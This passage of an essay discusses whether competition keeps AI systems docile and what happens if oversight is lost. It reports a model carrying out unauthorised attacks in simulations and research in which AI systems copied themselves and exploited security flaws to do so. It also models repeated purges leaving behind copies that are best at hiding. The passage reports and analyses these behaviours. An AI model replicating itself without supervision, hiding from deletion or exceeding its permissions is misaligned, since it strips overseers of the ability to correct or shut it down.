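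Passing a company's tests doesn't guarantee that a model is safer than the one before it. The UK AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already released, was more likely than two older models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations.

Earlier in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could keep up. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed. They would have had little reason to agree if they thought competition already rewarded enough caution.

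### What if nobody could check?

Market pressure for tame systems would probably weaken as AI became more capable. If agents that cut corners had a 30% advantage instead of 10%, people would have to catch about 23% of them in each generation, instead of 9%, to stop them from spreading. More capable agents would presumably also be harder to catch. A company that relied on its AI for everything might be unable to drop it, and an AI strong enough to take what it wanted wouldn't depend on customers to get it.

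Losing oversight would also undermine the argument that AI never evolved an urge to survive. So far, people have decided which systems to copy. If AIs started copying themselves without supervision, those best at surviving and spreading would become more common. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that this could be gravely dangerous. Müller and colleagues cite research in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, and other research in which they exploited security flaws to do so.

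Trying to delete such AIs could leave behind the ones that are hardest to delete, much as antibiotics leave behind resistant bacteria. Suppose one copy in a thousand is good at hiding, and each purge deletes 99% of the ordinary copies but only 90% of the ones that hide well. After three purges, about half of the remaining copies will be good at hiding.

Boudry expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without a true catastrophe. He also points out that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, but parasites need their hosts, and a self-sufficient AI wouldn't need people. He relies on docile AIs to hunt down the others, so people would first have to make sure that those AIs were docile. Boudry himself supports a ban on releasing AI agents that copy themselves. One of his readers suggests that escaped AIs might keep some of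 the tameness that people had bred into them, just as feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them.

Decency learned from human writing might last, because an AI that really cared about people would expect to do less for them if its goals changed. But it would have the same reason to keep any flaw in those goals, and without oversight nobody could correct the flaw. Greater intelligence would help the AI understand what people value, but wouldn't necessarily make it care more.

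Moral insight ought to grow with intelligence and wouldn't depend on supervision, but there is very little evidence that it would make an AI peaceful. A convincing test would need an AI that was far more intelligent than people and that nobody had trained to be good. If that AI turned out not to care about morality, people might have no way to stop it.
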